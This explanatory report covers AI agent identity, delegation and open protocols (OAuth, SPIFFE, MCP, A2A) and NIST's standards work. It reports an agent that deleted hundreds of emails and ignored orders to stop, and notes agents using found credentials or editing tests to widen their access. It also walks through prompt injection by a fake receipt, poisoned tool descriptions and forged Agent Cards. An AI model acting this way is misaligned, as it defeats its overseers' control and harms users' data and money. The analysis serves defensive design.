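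When the company retires the agent, it uses SCIM to remove the agent's account from the expense system. An administrator deletes the agent's registration from SPIRE, and the agent's last certificate soon expires.

### The same report with Ruth's password

Giving the agent her password would be quicker for Ruth. Fisher reports that people now commonly do this with both personal and work credentials. The agent would sign in as Ruth, fill in the same form and submit the same $511 report. The expense system's only log entry would show that Ruth's account submitted report 8841 at 14:03.

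| Question for the auditor | Agent with its own identity | Agent with Ruth's password |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted the report? | The expense agent, acting for Ruth | Someone or something using Ruth's account |
| What had Ruth allowed the agent to do? | Read receipts, and create and submit reports, for one hour | The company has no record |
| What else could the agent have done? | Nothing outside those permissions | Anything Ruth can do, including approving reports if she is a manager |
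| How can Ruth stop it? | She withdraws her approval | She changes her password, which also locks out every other program that uses it |
| Did Ruth ask it to claim the $61 for meals? | Only the agent's own log can show this | Only the agent's own log can show this |

Suppose the auditor discovers that the meals were a birthday dinner. Ruth says the agent must have picked up the wrong receipt, and the agent's maker says Ruth probably entered it herself. Because Ruth and the agent share a password, the expense system's log is consistent with both stories. The auditor might find other clues, such as a form completed in half a second, but a company shouldn't have to rely on them when money is missing.

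If the agent had its own identity, the log would rule out the maker's story. It still wouldn't show whether Ruth told the agent to include the dinner or the agent made a mistake, because she approved a type of action, not a particular list of expenses. To prove more, the company would need a reliable record of her request, or would have to show her the finished report and ask her to confirm it. Booth and colleagues ask how to log an agent's actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record. Actions are easier to log than intent because software can record every request an agent makes, but a model's stated reason for a request may not be the real one.

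The password also creates security risks. Hardt and colleagues point out that the program has to store it, typically in readable form, and that people often reuse passwords. Someone who broke into the agent's server could get into Ruth's other accounts. If the company requires a second login step, such as a code from her phone, she would have to pass on the codes or persuade an administrator to exempt her, which weakens her account even when no agent is using it.

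### What happens if an attacker hijacks the agent

The expense system also lets employees attach suppliers' invoices for the company to pay. Now suppose the agent has its own identity, and an attacker sends Ruth a fake hotel receipt with hidden instructions for the agent to change her bank account to the attacker's and attach an invoice for a $480 "conference fee".

The expense system rejects the first request because the token doesn't allow changes to bank accounts. With Ruth's password, the agent could probably have made the change. Narrow permissions are the main protection identity standards offer here.

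The second request succeeds. Attaching an invoice is a normal part of submitting a report, and $480 is well below the limit. SPIRE has identified the program correctly, because the attacker changed the text the model read, not the program. The token and Ruth's approval are both genuine. A strict zero trust system could repeat every identity check on every request and get the same correct results.

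Binding the token to a key doesn't help either. It would stop an attacker who persuaded the agent to send them the token, but this attacker doesn't need the token because the agent will submit the invoice for them. Despite the ten-minute limit, the attacker may have an hour, because a hijacked agent can keep exchanging the first token for new ones until Ruth's approval runs out.

The damage could spread further if the agent can run code on a server it shares with other programs. SPIFFE relies on the company to keep those programs apart. If the company doesn't, the attacker's code might steal the payroll program's credentials and get permissions that nobody gave the expense agent.

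Afterward, though, the agent's separate identity lets the company suspend it without locking any employees out, find every report it submitted that week, and check them for other false invoices. If agents had used employees' passwords, investigators would have to sort through everyone's reports and guess which ones a person had written.

Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the harm afterward. The identity standards they list mostly help limit the harm. Blocking the $480 invoice would require something else, such as a list of approved suppliers or a person who checks the report. Their proposal to track data flows could also help. If the expense system received a record that the invoice came from an outside email and not from Ruth, it could require her to confirm the payment first. An ordinary access token has no field for that information, so the company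 would have to add one and make sure the agent's software, not the model, filled it in.

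## What remains hard about agent identity and delegation?

Existing standards can show which agent filed an expense report and for whom if one company runs the agent, the login service and the expense system. They help much less when agents hand work to one another or when an agent belongs to a stranger.

NIST's February concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a preview of a November conference talk. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on a project website and now accepts feedback at any time. It still hasn't decided whether to build a demonstration. Galluzzo called the project "planned", but the NCCoE asks on its own page whether some other product would help more.

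NIST staff have also used the responses in a series of blog posts. In August 2026, Fisher drew on them to describe five poor practices, and argued that most problems with agents' identities are decades old. In October, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published design tenets for the systems that manage those identities.

### Five old mistakes

People let agents log in as them. A group of identity specialists ranked this practice above any new technical exploit as the most pressing threat to agent systems in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Members of the group reported that private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to study possible acquisitions, and that insurers had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If a customer disputes one of those decisions, the insurer's records will name a person who may never have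 seen the claim.

Developers also give agents keys that last too long. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends to use a service, and it works for anyone who has it. Fisher notes that such keys usually give broad access and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Access tokens can be nearly as bad. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires, so most should expire within minutes, but the OpenID Foundation group had seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents.

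Companies can't fix all of this themselves. According to the same group, OpenAI and Anthropic still required API keys for direct access to their models in March 2026. A company that wanted to keep those keys away from its agents had to run a separate gateway to hold them.

The third mistake is overly broad access. Fisher expects agents to make this problem worse because they work fast and try several routes to a goal. An agent may find a forgotten password and use it to get access nobody gave it. Narrow permissions for the agent therefore aren't enough if the company has left old credentials where the agent can find them.

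Many people also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. The agent can then open every file its user can open, and the logs attribute its actions to the user. Fisher accepts that this will continue because developers like to work locally, and recommends isolating such agents in a sandbox, such as a container. But the more the sandbox restricts the agent, the less the agent can do with the documents its user wanted help with.

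All four habits persist because they are quick. The OpenID Foundation group reported that companies were giving their identity teams days, not months, to connect agents. A reader from the software project Atsign commented under Fisher's post that guidance wouldn't change this and the safe method has to become the easiest one. Atsign sells its own approach to the problem, but Fisher says much the same about consumers.

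#### Asking people too often

Fisher also warns about consent fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Attackers already exploit this. After stealing a password, they sometimes send repeated login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop, so the approval is not evidence of consent.

Agents can also request information that users should not give them. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation that lets users supply missing details during a task. It works well for questions like "Aisle or window?", but an agent could also use it to ask for a password. The protocol's developers warn against using it for sensitive information.

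SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, told NIST that requiring a person to approve a new OAuth connection for every interaction creates needless work. It proposed giving each agent its own identity and having software grant permissions for purposes a person can understand. Fisher mentions that AI developers are also working on having the user approve a "flight plan" for the whole task. Approving one plan carefully is probably safer than approving thirty later requests carelessly. But the plan protects the user only if software outside the model stops the agent when it departs from the plan. That could also block useful changes, such as choosing another flight when the first is full, and people use agents partly because they can make such changes.

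### When one agent calls another

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant agent to book a flight to Denver on the 14th for up to $600. The assistant calls a travel agent (also software), which finds a flight for $385. The travel agent then calls a payment agent, which pays the airline through the company's card system. Each agent should receive only the part of Ruth's authority that its step requires.

| Who holds the authority | What they may do | For how long |
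|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Spend her team's travel budget, and much else | As long as she has the job |
| Assistant | Arrange one flight to Denver on the 14th for up to $600 | One hour |
| Travel agent | Reserve that flight, without seeing Ruth's calendar | Fifteen minutes |
| Payment agent | Pay one airline $385, once | Two minutes |

With these limits, an attacker who hijacked the payment agent could at worst send $385 to an airline.

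In practice, the limits disappear easily. The assistant might pass its own token to the travel agent, which could then do everything the assistant can. Or the payment agent might use its own permanent account at the card system, which would then receive a request from the payment agent with no information about Ruth, the assistant or the $600. The OpenID Foundation group describes the same outcome for a chain of four, in which the request reaching the last service may identify only "Agent D". This missing information makes confused deputy attacks easier, because the card system can't distinguish Ruth's request from one an attacker started.

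A limit can also get lost because it exists only in words. If the assistant writes "Book the Denver flight on the 14th" and leaves out the price, the travel agent can't know about the $600 limit. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* (Astral, 2026), written by an AI agent with a human operator, reports a similar case from February 2026. Meta's director of AI alignment had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but the agent had full access to the mailbox. When the software condensed the agent's memory to save space, the instruction dropped out, and the agent deleted hundreds of emails. It ignored typed orders to stop, so the director had to disconnect the machine.

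OAuth's token exchange, which the expense example used to show that an agent was acting for Ruth, can record a longer chain of delegation by nesting the earlier agents inside the token. But the standard includes those earlier agents only as a record, and the receiving system must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The login service also decides whether each new token grants fewer permissions than the last, so a careless configuration can pass on every permission.

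The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a stricter method. Each agent that delegates adds a signed record of who authorized whom, when and for what. Permissions can only shrink with each delegation. The card system could check every signature from Ruth to the payment agent without contacting anyone.

However, if the card system checks a permission without contacting anyone, it will keep accepting that permission until it expires, even if Ruth cancels the trip. Software also has to determine whether one permission is narrower than another. It can easily compare $385 with $600, but it can't determine that paying an airline is part of "arranging a flight" unless somebody has defined how the two are related. An administrator can do that within one company, but separate companies would first need to agree on the vocabulary.

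WorkOS, which sells login software, advises companies that depend on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". A cautious company might respond by forbidding its agents to delegate at all. Such a ban could backfire because the travel agent would still need to pay the airline. Someone would give it the payment agent's password, and the company would be back to shared credentials with even less of a record. Karp (2026) also argues against such bans in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*.

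### What the newer specifications add

Fisher names several specifications that fill gaps in OAuth and SPIFFE. Most come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards. The Denver booking shows what each would add.

#### Demonstrating Proof of Possession

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one way to bind a token to its owner's private key, as Hardt and colleagues recommend. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. With every request, the agent's software signs a short statement of the request's web address, type and time. The card system checks that the signature matches the fingerprint.

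#### Rich Authorization Requests

An ordinary OAuth scope might permit an agent to "create payments". With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent's software requests a structured permission, such as a payment of $385 to one airline, which includes the amount missing from Ruth's expense token. The card system's owner still has to define the fields and write software to enforce them, because the specification provides the format but leaves most of the vocabulary to each industry.

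#### Transaction Tokens

When a request enters a company's systems, a central service can issue a signed Transaction Token that records who made the request and its important details. Later programs pass the token on but can't alter those details. So the payment agent's server would receive "Denver, the 14th, up to $600" even if the assistant had left the price out of its message, and it could refuse to pay $900. These tokens are meant for systems that already trust one another, so they don't solve the problem once the chain leaves the company.

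#### WIMSE and the identity assertion grant

Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends the kind of program identity that SPIFFE provides. If the assistant runs on one company's cloud and the travel agent on another's, each can verify the other program's identity, but it needs another source to determine what that program is allowed to do.

A specification called Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant covers part of that. Ruth's employer confirms to an outside application that she has logged in, and the application issues its own token for her agent. An administrator can decide in advance which applications may take part, so Ruth doesn't have to approve each one. This addresses some of SpruceID's complaint, but only for applications that already trust her employer's login service.

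#### AuthZEN

The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API (AuthZEN) standardizes how a system requests an authorization decision from a separate policy service. The card system would send the names of the agent and the action, the thing the action affects, and any relevant context, and the policy service would return a yes or a no. If at noon the company bans travel to Denver, the policy service can refuse payment for a Denver trip at 12:01 even though the agent's token is still valid. But the decision can be wrong if the card system sends incomplete or inaccurate context.

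A company could use all of these together, and they mostly complement each other. But that would be a lot of work for a small task like booking a flight to Denver, which is one reason small developers may keep using API keys.

### Agents that nobody registered

Ruth's employer can register every agent in her chain, but a dentist can't do the same for every patient's agents. The NCCoE left agents like these, which come from outside the organization, out of its first phase.

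Fisher says businesses have little or no control over consumers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. If an agent runs in a patient's own browser, the dentist's website receives requests from the patient's usual internet address, with the patient's login. Many websites look for signs of automation, such as inhumanly fast typing, and block it. These checks block the patient's agent along with a scalper's script, since detecting a program doesn't show whether a patient sent it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution" and expect trust in shopping by agents to erode without accountability.

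Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has promoted a system that could let honest agents identify themselves, in which an agent's operator signs each request with a key that websites can look up. But if websites block agents that identify themselves and let in agents that pose as people, users will choose agents that pose as people. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that tie agents to their users, although Fisher calls this an early effort. Websites would also have to treat agents with these credentials well enough that people want to use the credentials.

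The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds general agreement that NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. It reports that Okta, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and other companies want agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and access that can be cancelled very quickly. The companies disagree about who should issue agents' names and who should vouch for them.

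GoDaddy proposes basing agents' names on internet domain names. An agent called *booking.example.com* would belong to whoever controls example.com. Websites already have ways to check that, so the system would be quick to adopt. But domain registrations lapse, and a stranger who bought an abandoned domain might inherit its agents' good reputation. Scammers can also cheaply register convincing domains, as they already do for fake delivery notices.

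Astral prefers decentralized identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. An owner proves control of an identifier with a private key, and doesn't need a domain name or an employer. On the network behind the social media service Bluesky, an agent can move from one host to another and keep its identifier and data. Astral counts more than 40 autonomous agents there, enough to show that the method works but far too few to show how it handles fraud. A decentralized identifier proves that an agent still has the same owner, but not that the owner is honest, and an owner with a bad reputation can create a new identifier for free.

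The OpenID Foundation group thinks the bigger gap is deciding whom to trust. It proposes trust anchors, organizations whose signatures many others accept. A dental association, for example, could sign a list of approved makers of booking agents, and each dentist's software would trace an agent's credentials back to the association. If any link failed, the software would refuse the agent instead of falling back on an old list. This could work with either kind of name. But the association would decide which agents can book a dentist, and a small developer might find its approval harder to get than meeting any technical requirement.

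Vendors are moving ahead before NIST chooses an approach. *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, Okta presented an alliance of technology companies with a shared design for securing agents. If the alliance's customers adopt that design, it could become the usual one before the NCCoE finishes its project.

### What an agent does with its access

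One reader of Fisher's post objected that identity management can't simply extend to agents: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar point about the web, where a website can use an identity system to learn who is visiting but not to decide whether to let them in. NIST did not reply to the reader under the post, but the post itself partly answers the objection. It calls identity a foundation and adds narrow permissions, sandboxes and sparing use of human approval.

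The objection is correct, and the fake $480 invoice that passed every identity check in Ruth's expense report is an example. But permissions still matter a lot for agents, as the deleted emails show. The director's only limit on the agent was a written instruction, which the software lost. A token without the right to delete would have saved the emails no matter what the model did. Astral draws the same lesson and asks NIST to distinguish limits that software enforces from limits that depend on the agent's cooperation.

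Permissions can also specify an agent's actions more precisely than the objection implies. "Pay this airline $385, once" leaves very little room for misuse, but someone has to choose the airline and the amount. If Ruth chooses, she might as well book the flight herself, and if the travel agent chooses, a false price on a web page can mislead it. To limit how an agent can misuse its access, a company must therefore either limit the decisions the agent can make or find a second, independent check on those decisions.

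Combinations of permitted actions are harder still. An agent might properly be allowed to read a customer list and to create a public web page, but do serious damage by doing one after the other. Astral cites an experiment in which chains of harmless-looking steps led agents built on GPT-4.1 to a harmful result more than 90% of the time, and the best defense reduced that rate by only about 29%. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often, but access systems still normally check one request at a time. Writing rules for sequences is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 20 tools, there are 380 ordered sequences of two different tools and 6,840 of three.

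1Password, which makes password management software, wants an agent's access to change as it works. DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*, give the example of an agent that installs new software, starting with access to a test system and needing access to the live system only after the tests pass. They want software to collect fresh evidence about the agent around the time of each action, such as where it is running and who started it, and to grant only the access that evidence justifies. They also asked NIST to require zero trust, arguing that any system open to prompt injection should be treated as compromised. 1Password sells a product for this, but the design is sensible as long as the test results come from somewhere the agent can't edit. Otherwise, an agent could give itself access to the live system by changing the tests.

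DePriest and colleagues also recommended that NIST treat writing software and installing it as separate uses of agents, which the concept paper had combined. A mistake on a live system reaches customers immediately, without the chance for review that a draft allows.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) goes furthest. It proposes that agents pass a behavioral safety certification before they may act in sensitive settings, and that insurers take the result into account. This at least addresses what an agent does, but a certificate describes the agent as tested, and developers often change models and instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) would help, because it ties each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model, and has systems check both at every critical operation.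 An updated agent would then no longer match its old certificate, but a hijacked agent would still match its certificate and pass SPIRE's checks.

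## Which open protocols connect agents, and what does NIST do for them?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, including those owned by strangers. Technology companies, not NIST, created both protocols, and a foundation whose members include those companies now oversees them.

Both protocols are meant to reduce the number of custom connections developers have to build. If *m* agents each use *n* tools without a shared protocol, developers may have to write a connector for every pair, up to *m* × *n* in total. With a protocol, each agent and each tool has to support it once, which takes *m* + *n* implementations. For 20 agents and 30 tools, that is 50 implementations instead of up to 600 connectors. Agents that call one another have the same problem, since *k* agents form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty agents could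 need 190 custom connections, or 20 implementations of one protocol.

These are upper limits, because not every agent needs every tool. A payroll agent, for example, has no use for a weather service. A company with one agent and three tools saves nothing, since it would write three connectors without the protocol but have to add protocol support to the agent and all three tools with it. Larger users do face repeated work without a shared protocol. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in finance and supply chains who had to write new code for each pairing of agents and start again with every new vendor.

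### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the three parts of MCP. The host is the application a person uses, such as an assistant on a phone. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same computer as the host or on a remote one. For each server, the host creates a separate client, the component that handles the connection.

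Suppose the dentist from earlier runs an MCP server for bookings, and a patient asks an assistant to move an appointment.

1. The host creates one client for the patient's calendar and another for the dentist's server. A client may first ask a server which versions and features it supports, but it doesn't have to.
2. The second client asks the dentist's server for its tools. The server returns two, called *find_slots* and *book_slot*, each with a description in plain language and a formal list of the inputs it needs.
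3. The host adds those descriptions to the model's input, along with the patient's request.
4. The model outputs a request to use *find_slots* for the week of December 14, and the client sends it to the server.
5. The server returns the free slots, and the host adds them to the model's input.
6. The model picks Thursday at ten and requests *book_slot*.

The message in step 4 is short. Leaving out the version and feature details that every request must carry, it would look like this:

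```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_slots",
            "arguments": {"week_of": "2026-12-14"}}}
```

The "id" lets the client match the response to the request. If the model requests a week that has already passed, the server can return an error in plain language, and the model can correct the date and try again. The server can also request more input, such as the patient's agreement to a late-change fee. The client then gets the patient's answer and resends the original request with the answer attached.

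The assistant didn't have to be taught about this particular dentist, because the model works out how to use *book_slot* from its description. Two dentists can therefore offer quite different tools without first agreeing on a vocabulary. Older ways of connecting software generally needed that agreement, or a programmer to bridge the differences. The drawback is that the descriptions give attackers one more place to put text for the model to read.

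Until July 2026, a client and server began by exchanging setup messages, and the server then kept a record of the session. This made it harder to run large services, which use many copies of a server and had to send each request to a copy with access to the right session. The version released on July 28 dropped sessions, so any copy can now answer any request. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as a slot it is holding for the patient, gives the model a reference number to send back later. The number shouldn't grant access by itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises servers that require a login to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the number.

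MCP is widely used. In announcing the July version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems often fetch the same software repeatedly. The same announcement includes a more informative comment, that agents now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries at Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software.

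### Where permission comes in

Login is optional in MCP. A public weather service can reasonably go without it, but a dentist's server that did so would let anyone move any patient's appointment. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets login rules for servers that clients reach over the web. A server running on the user's own computer gets its credentials from that computer instead.

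On the web, the server refuses the client's first request because it carries no token. In its refusal, the server points the client to its login service and ideally lists the permissions the request needs. The client opens that service in the patient's browser, and the patient signs in and approves. The client then receives an OAuth access token, which it attaches to every later request. If the agent later tries something the token doesn't cover, the server can refuse again and name the missing permission, and the client can ask the patient to approve it.

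An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it must not pass tokens on to other services. In Ruth's trip to Denver, one way to lose control was for her assistant to hand its own token to the next agent. A server that follows these rules rejects that token unless the login service issued it for that server.

The July version also addressed a weakness in the login process. A client that deals with many servers also deals with many login services, and an attacker could run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker makes the client mistake one login service for another, so the client sends the attacker a code that a legitimate service issued. The attacker can then try to exchange that code for access to the user's account. Login services should now state their identity in the reply, and clients must check it before using the code. The protection is incomplete because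 login services may still omit their identity, though the maintainers expect to make it compulsory. The July version also bars clients from reusing credentials from one login service at another.

Login rules don't prevent a malicious tool from misleading the model. MCP keeps servers apart, so the dentist's server can't see the patient's calendar or the rest of the conversation. But the model reads text from both servers. Hidden instructions in the dentist's list of free slots could lead the model to read the whole calendar and include it in its next request to the dentist's server, and every message would be valid under the protocol.

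MCP's maintainers mostly offer advice. They say applications should show people what a tool is about to receive and always let them refuse a call. They also require clients to distrust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server, since a dishonest one could label a tool that deletes files as harmless. Showing people each request only helps if they read it, so Fisher's warning about consent fatigue applies here too. A fixed rule in the host that calendar entries never go to a dentist would be more dependable, but MCP doesn't supply one, so someone has to write it.

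### How one agent hands work to another

An MCP tool is usually a function with defined inputs. An outside agent is harder to describe, because it makes its own plan and may take an hour. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that reads the inventory through MCP and uses A2A to get quotes from suppliers' agents. The suppliers wouldn't want to reveal how their agents set prices, and they don't have to, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (A2A Protocol) defines a way for agents to work together without access to each other's memory, tools or internal state.

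The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains it for developers. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The card is normally in the same place on every website, so another agent can find it from the site's name.

Suppose Ruth's assistant is using a travel company's agent to book her flight. It reads the company's card, finds that the agent books flights, and sends a message requesting a flight to Denver on the 14th for up to $600. The company's agent might answer a simple question directly, but for a booking it creates a task, which has its own number and moves through defined states.

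| State | What it could mean for the Denver trip |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The travel agent has received the request |
| Working | It is comparing flights |
| Input required | It needs to know whether Ruth wants an aisle seat |
| Authorization required | It needs approval to spend $385 |
| Completed | It has booked the flight and returned the itinerary |
| Failed | The airline's booking system was down |
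| Canceled | Ruth called off the trip |
| Rejected | The travel agent doesn't accept the job |

The assistant can check the task's state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the travel agent a web address for sending updates. The last option suits long tasks because the assistant doesn't have to stay connected.

When an agent the assistant has delegated to marks its task "authorization required", the assistant can put its own task for Ruth into the same state and pass the question up to her. In a longer chain, each agent can do the same. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains two safeguards. Credentials should go through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read a password sent with the messages. And a credential Ruth supplies for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task.

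This gives an agent a standard way to ask for permission, which OAuth's token exchange lacks. But the travel agent decides when to ask, so it may not ask if the assistant left out the $600 limit. The assistant could send the limit as structured data instead of prose, but A2A does little to help the two companies agree on what such a field means, because a card describes an agent's skills only with names, tags and examples.

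#### Fake and poisoned cards

The card is also A2A's most obvious weak point. Ghumare cites a Cloud Security Alliance analysis that ranked fake cards among the main threats, and describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so work meant for the travel company goes to the attacker. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, where the assistant's model will read them.

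A2A's developers responded with signed cards. The card's owner signs it with a private key, and version 1.0 specifies how to produce and check the signature. A copy with a changed address will fail the check. But the signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it. The assistant's maker still has to decide whether to trust that owner, because a dishonest owner can sign a card that contains hidden instructions.

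Other rules in A2A address smaller security risks. An agent should refuse to send notifications to private network addresses, because an attacker could otherwise register such an address and use the agent to reach machines inside a company's network. It should also give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Different replies would let a stranger find real task numbers by guessing.

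A2A also doesn't include a standard directory of agents, so companies have to build or buy one. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a separate Agent Payments Protocol to run alongside A2A, but the foundation gives no figures for purchases made with it.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 150 organizations back A2A. An organization can be listed as a backer while doing little with the protocol, so products are better evidence of adoption. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A in their cloud services. The Chinese company Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that people can ask them to send messages and start calls.

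### Who decides what changes

Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation on December 9, 2025, with MCP among its first projects. A2A, already at the Linux Foundation, joined on August 17, 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

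Under the old arrangement, a single company could change a protocol to suit itself. The new one should be better for anyone worried about depending on a rival's product, but it doesn't give every user an equal say. According to A2A Protocol Guide, an unofficial site, the companies on A2A's technical steering committee when it formed in 2025 were AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. All eight are large sellers of business technology. The committee publishes its meetings, so small developers can at least find out where the discussions take place.

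Changes to MCP go through numbered written proposals that anyone can read. According to the change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each proposal has a sponsor with defined responsibilities. The maintainers also adopted a policy that features must stay available for at least twelve months after being marked for removal.

When Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation, InfoQ (2025) quoted a user who thought the move was "far too early" for a protocol barely a year old. Less than eight months later, the maintainers removed sessions, and developers who relied on them had to rewrite their servers. Version 1.0 of A2A also broke software written to read messages in the previous version, and its JavaScript developer kit wasn't ready for general use until four months after the specification. Both projects give developers ways to support old and new versions together, but the *m* + *n* count leaves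 out that extra work because it assumes that everyone supports the protocol only once.

The changes fixed real problems, which any protocol will have when hardly anyone has tried it at scale. A government agency would still be unwise to write a specific version of either protocol into a rule.

### What NIST and NSF have done

NIST promised to foster open-source protocols through meetings, gap analyses and talks with developers, none of which involves writing a protocol or choosing one over others. Neither its launch notice nor the initiative's page names an agent protocol, such as MCP or A2A. CAISI has released AgentDojo-Inspect, but that open-source code is for testing agents, not connecting them.

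The NCCoE's concept paper comes closest to singling out a protocol, because its list of standards and protocols for a possible demonstration includes MCP but not A2A. This suggests that NIST's staff take MCP seriously, but it isn't an endorsement.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides the funding. In a letter to researchers, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent Ecosystems*, it invites proposals on agent protocols under the open-source program that the initiative's page mentions. Jamison (2026) reported on the letter in *NSF Encourages PESOSE Proposals Focused on AI Agent Protocols*, a week after NIST launched the initiative. NSF wants protocols that let agents work across organizations "without custom connectors", support large networks of agents, and have security features such as identity checks and complete audit records. The letter doesn't name a current agent protocol.

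The program is small and covers every kind of open-source project. Rabanal, in *NSF PESOSE*, gives the maximum awards:

- about 30 awards of up to $300,000 to plan an organization that would manage an open-source project
- about 10 awards of up to $1.5 million to set one up
- about 10 awards of up to $1.5 million to improve the safety, security and privacy of an existing project

That comes to at most $39 million, close to the $40 million budget in *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, NJIT's summary of the program. Agent protocols will get an unknown share. The first proposals were due on September 1, 2026, and the next are due on March 2, 2027. NSF often takes about six months to review proposals, so the program has probably had little effect on any agent protocol yet.

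Rabanal also says NSF doesn't intend the program to pay for developing open-source tools or to support communities that already have plenty of resources. Some of the world's richest companies back MCP and A2A, so neither seems likely to get funding. The money could instead help a university group turn a tool that tests whether agents follow a protocol into a lasting project, or support a smaller protocol for laboratory equipment. This would be useful because companies have less reason to fund such work, but it is a much more modest role than "investing in agent protocols" might suggest.

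NSF compares the effort to TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet, which NSF and the Defense Department's research agency funded early on. The comparison is flattering, because the government paid for TCP/IP research before there was much of a commercial market. The government got involved with agent protocols only after companies had built them and given them to a foundation.

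#### What commentators credit NIST with

Some commentators describe a much larger program. Meta Intelligence, a technology website, writes that NIST's initiative adopts A2A and MCP as its "interoperability baselines", requires compliant systems to use or be compatible with MCP, defines five levels of interoperability, and will produce a profile in late 2026 that companies can certify against. None of this appears in NIST's launch notice or on the initiative's page, and NIST has no power to require a company to use MCP. The article also gets the initiative's three pillars wrong, listing them as interoperability, security, and testing. A business that delayed a purchase to wait for the certificate would be waiting for something that isn't in NIST's announcement.

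MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, makes a milder version of the mistake. It says NIST is evaluating MCP and expects the resulting framework to shape federal purchasing for years. "Evaluating" has some basis, since the concept paper asks for comments on how such standards could apply to agents. But asking for comments isn't the same as testing the protocol, and NIST has published no conclusions about MCP.

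NIST has good reasons to stay neutral. Wallsten and Lam warned that even a voluntary choice would give one company's design a lasting advantage. MCP and A2A have also both changed too much this year to be safe choices. But neutrality makes it harder to achieve the initiative's national aim of US dominance in the technology. Both protocols came from American companies, but those companies can't keep Chinese competitors from using open protocols. A week after NIST launched the initiative, Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named Huawei, which has been under US trade restrictions since 2019, among its new Gold members. A protocol that excluded Chinese competitors would connect fewer agents.

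## Who writes standards for agents, in the United States and abroad?

Committees of experts, most of whom are paid by companies, write most technical standards, and several of these committees are now working on standards for AI agents. The US government takes part in this work but doesn't run it. China's government organizes its own standards work and plans to make some of the resulting standards compulsory.

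### How a committee makes a standard

The most formal way to set an international standard is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. For example, a country that wants a standard for recording which person authorized an agent could propose one through its national body.

1. The country proposes the project, and the other members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start it. Several of them also have to promise experts. On a list of new proposals from ISO (2026), members had about 12 weeks to vote.
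2. A small working group writes a draft.
3. The committee's members send comments, which the working group has to answer. This step often happens more than once.
4. National members vote on the near-final text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard. Members review it at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

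Consensus here means that no important group maintains a serious objection, even if some members disagree. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, backed a nine-month extension for a standard that classifies AI methods in October 2024, although the United Kingdom objected. Proposals on ISO's list were on a 36-month track, so a project that members approve now would produce a standard around the end of 2029.

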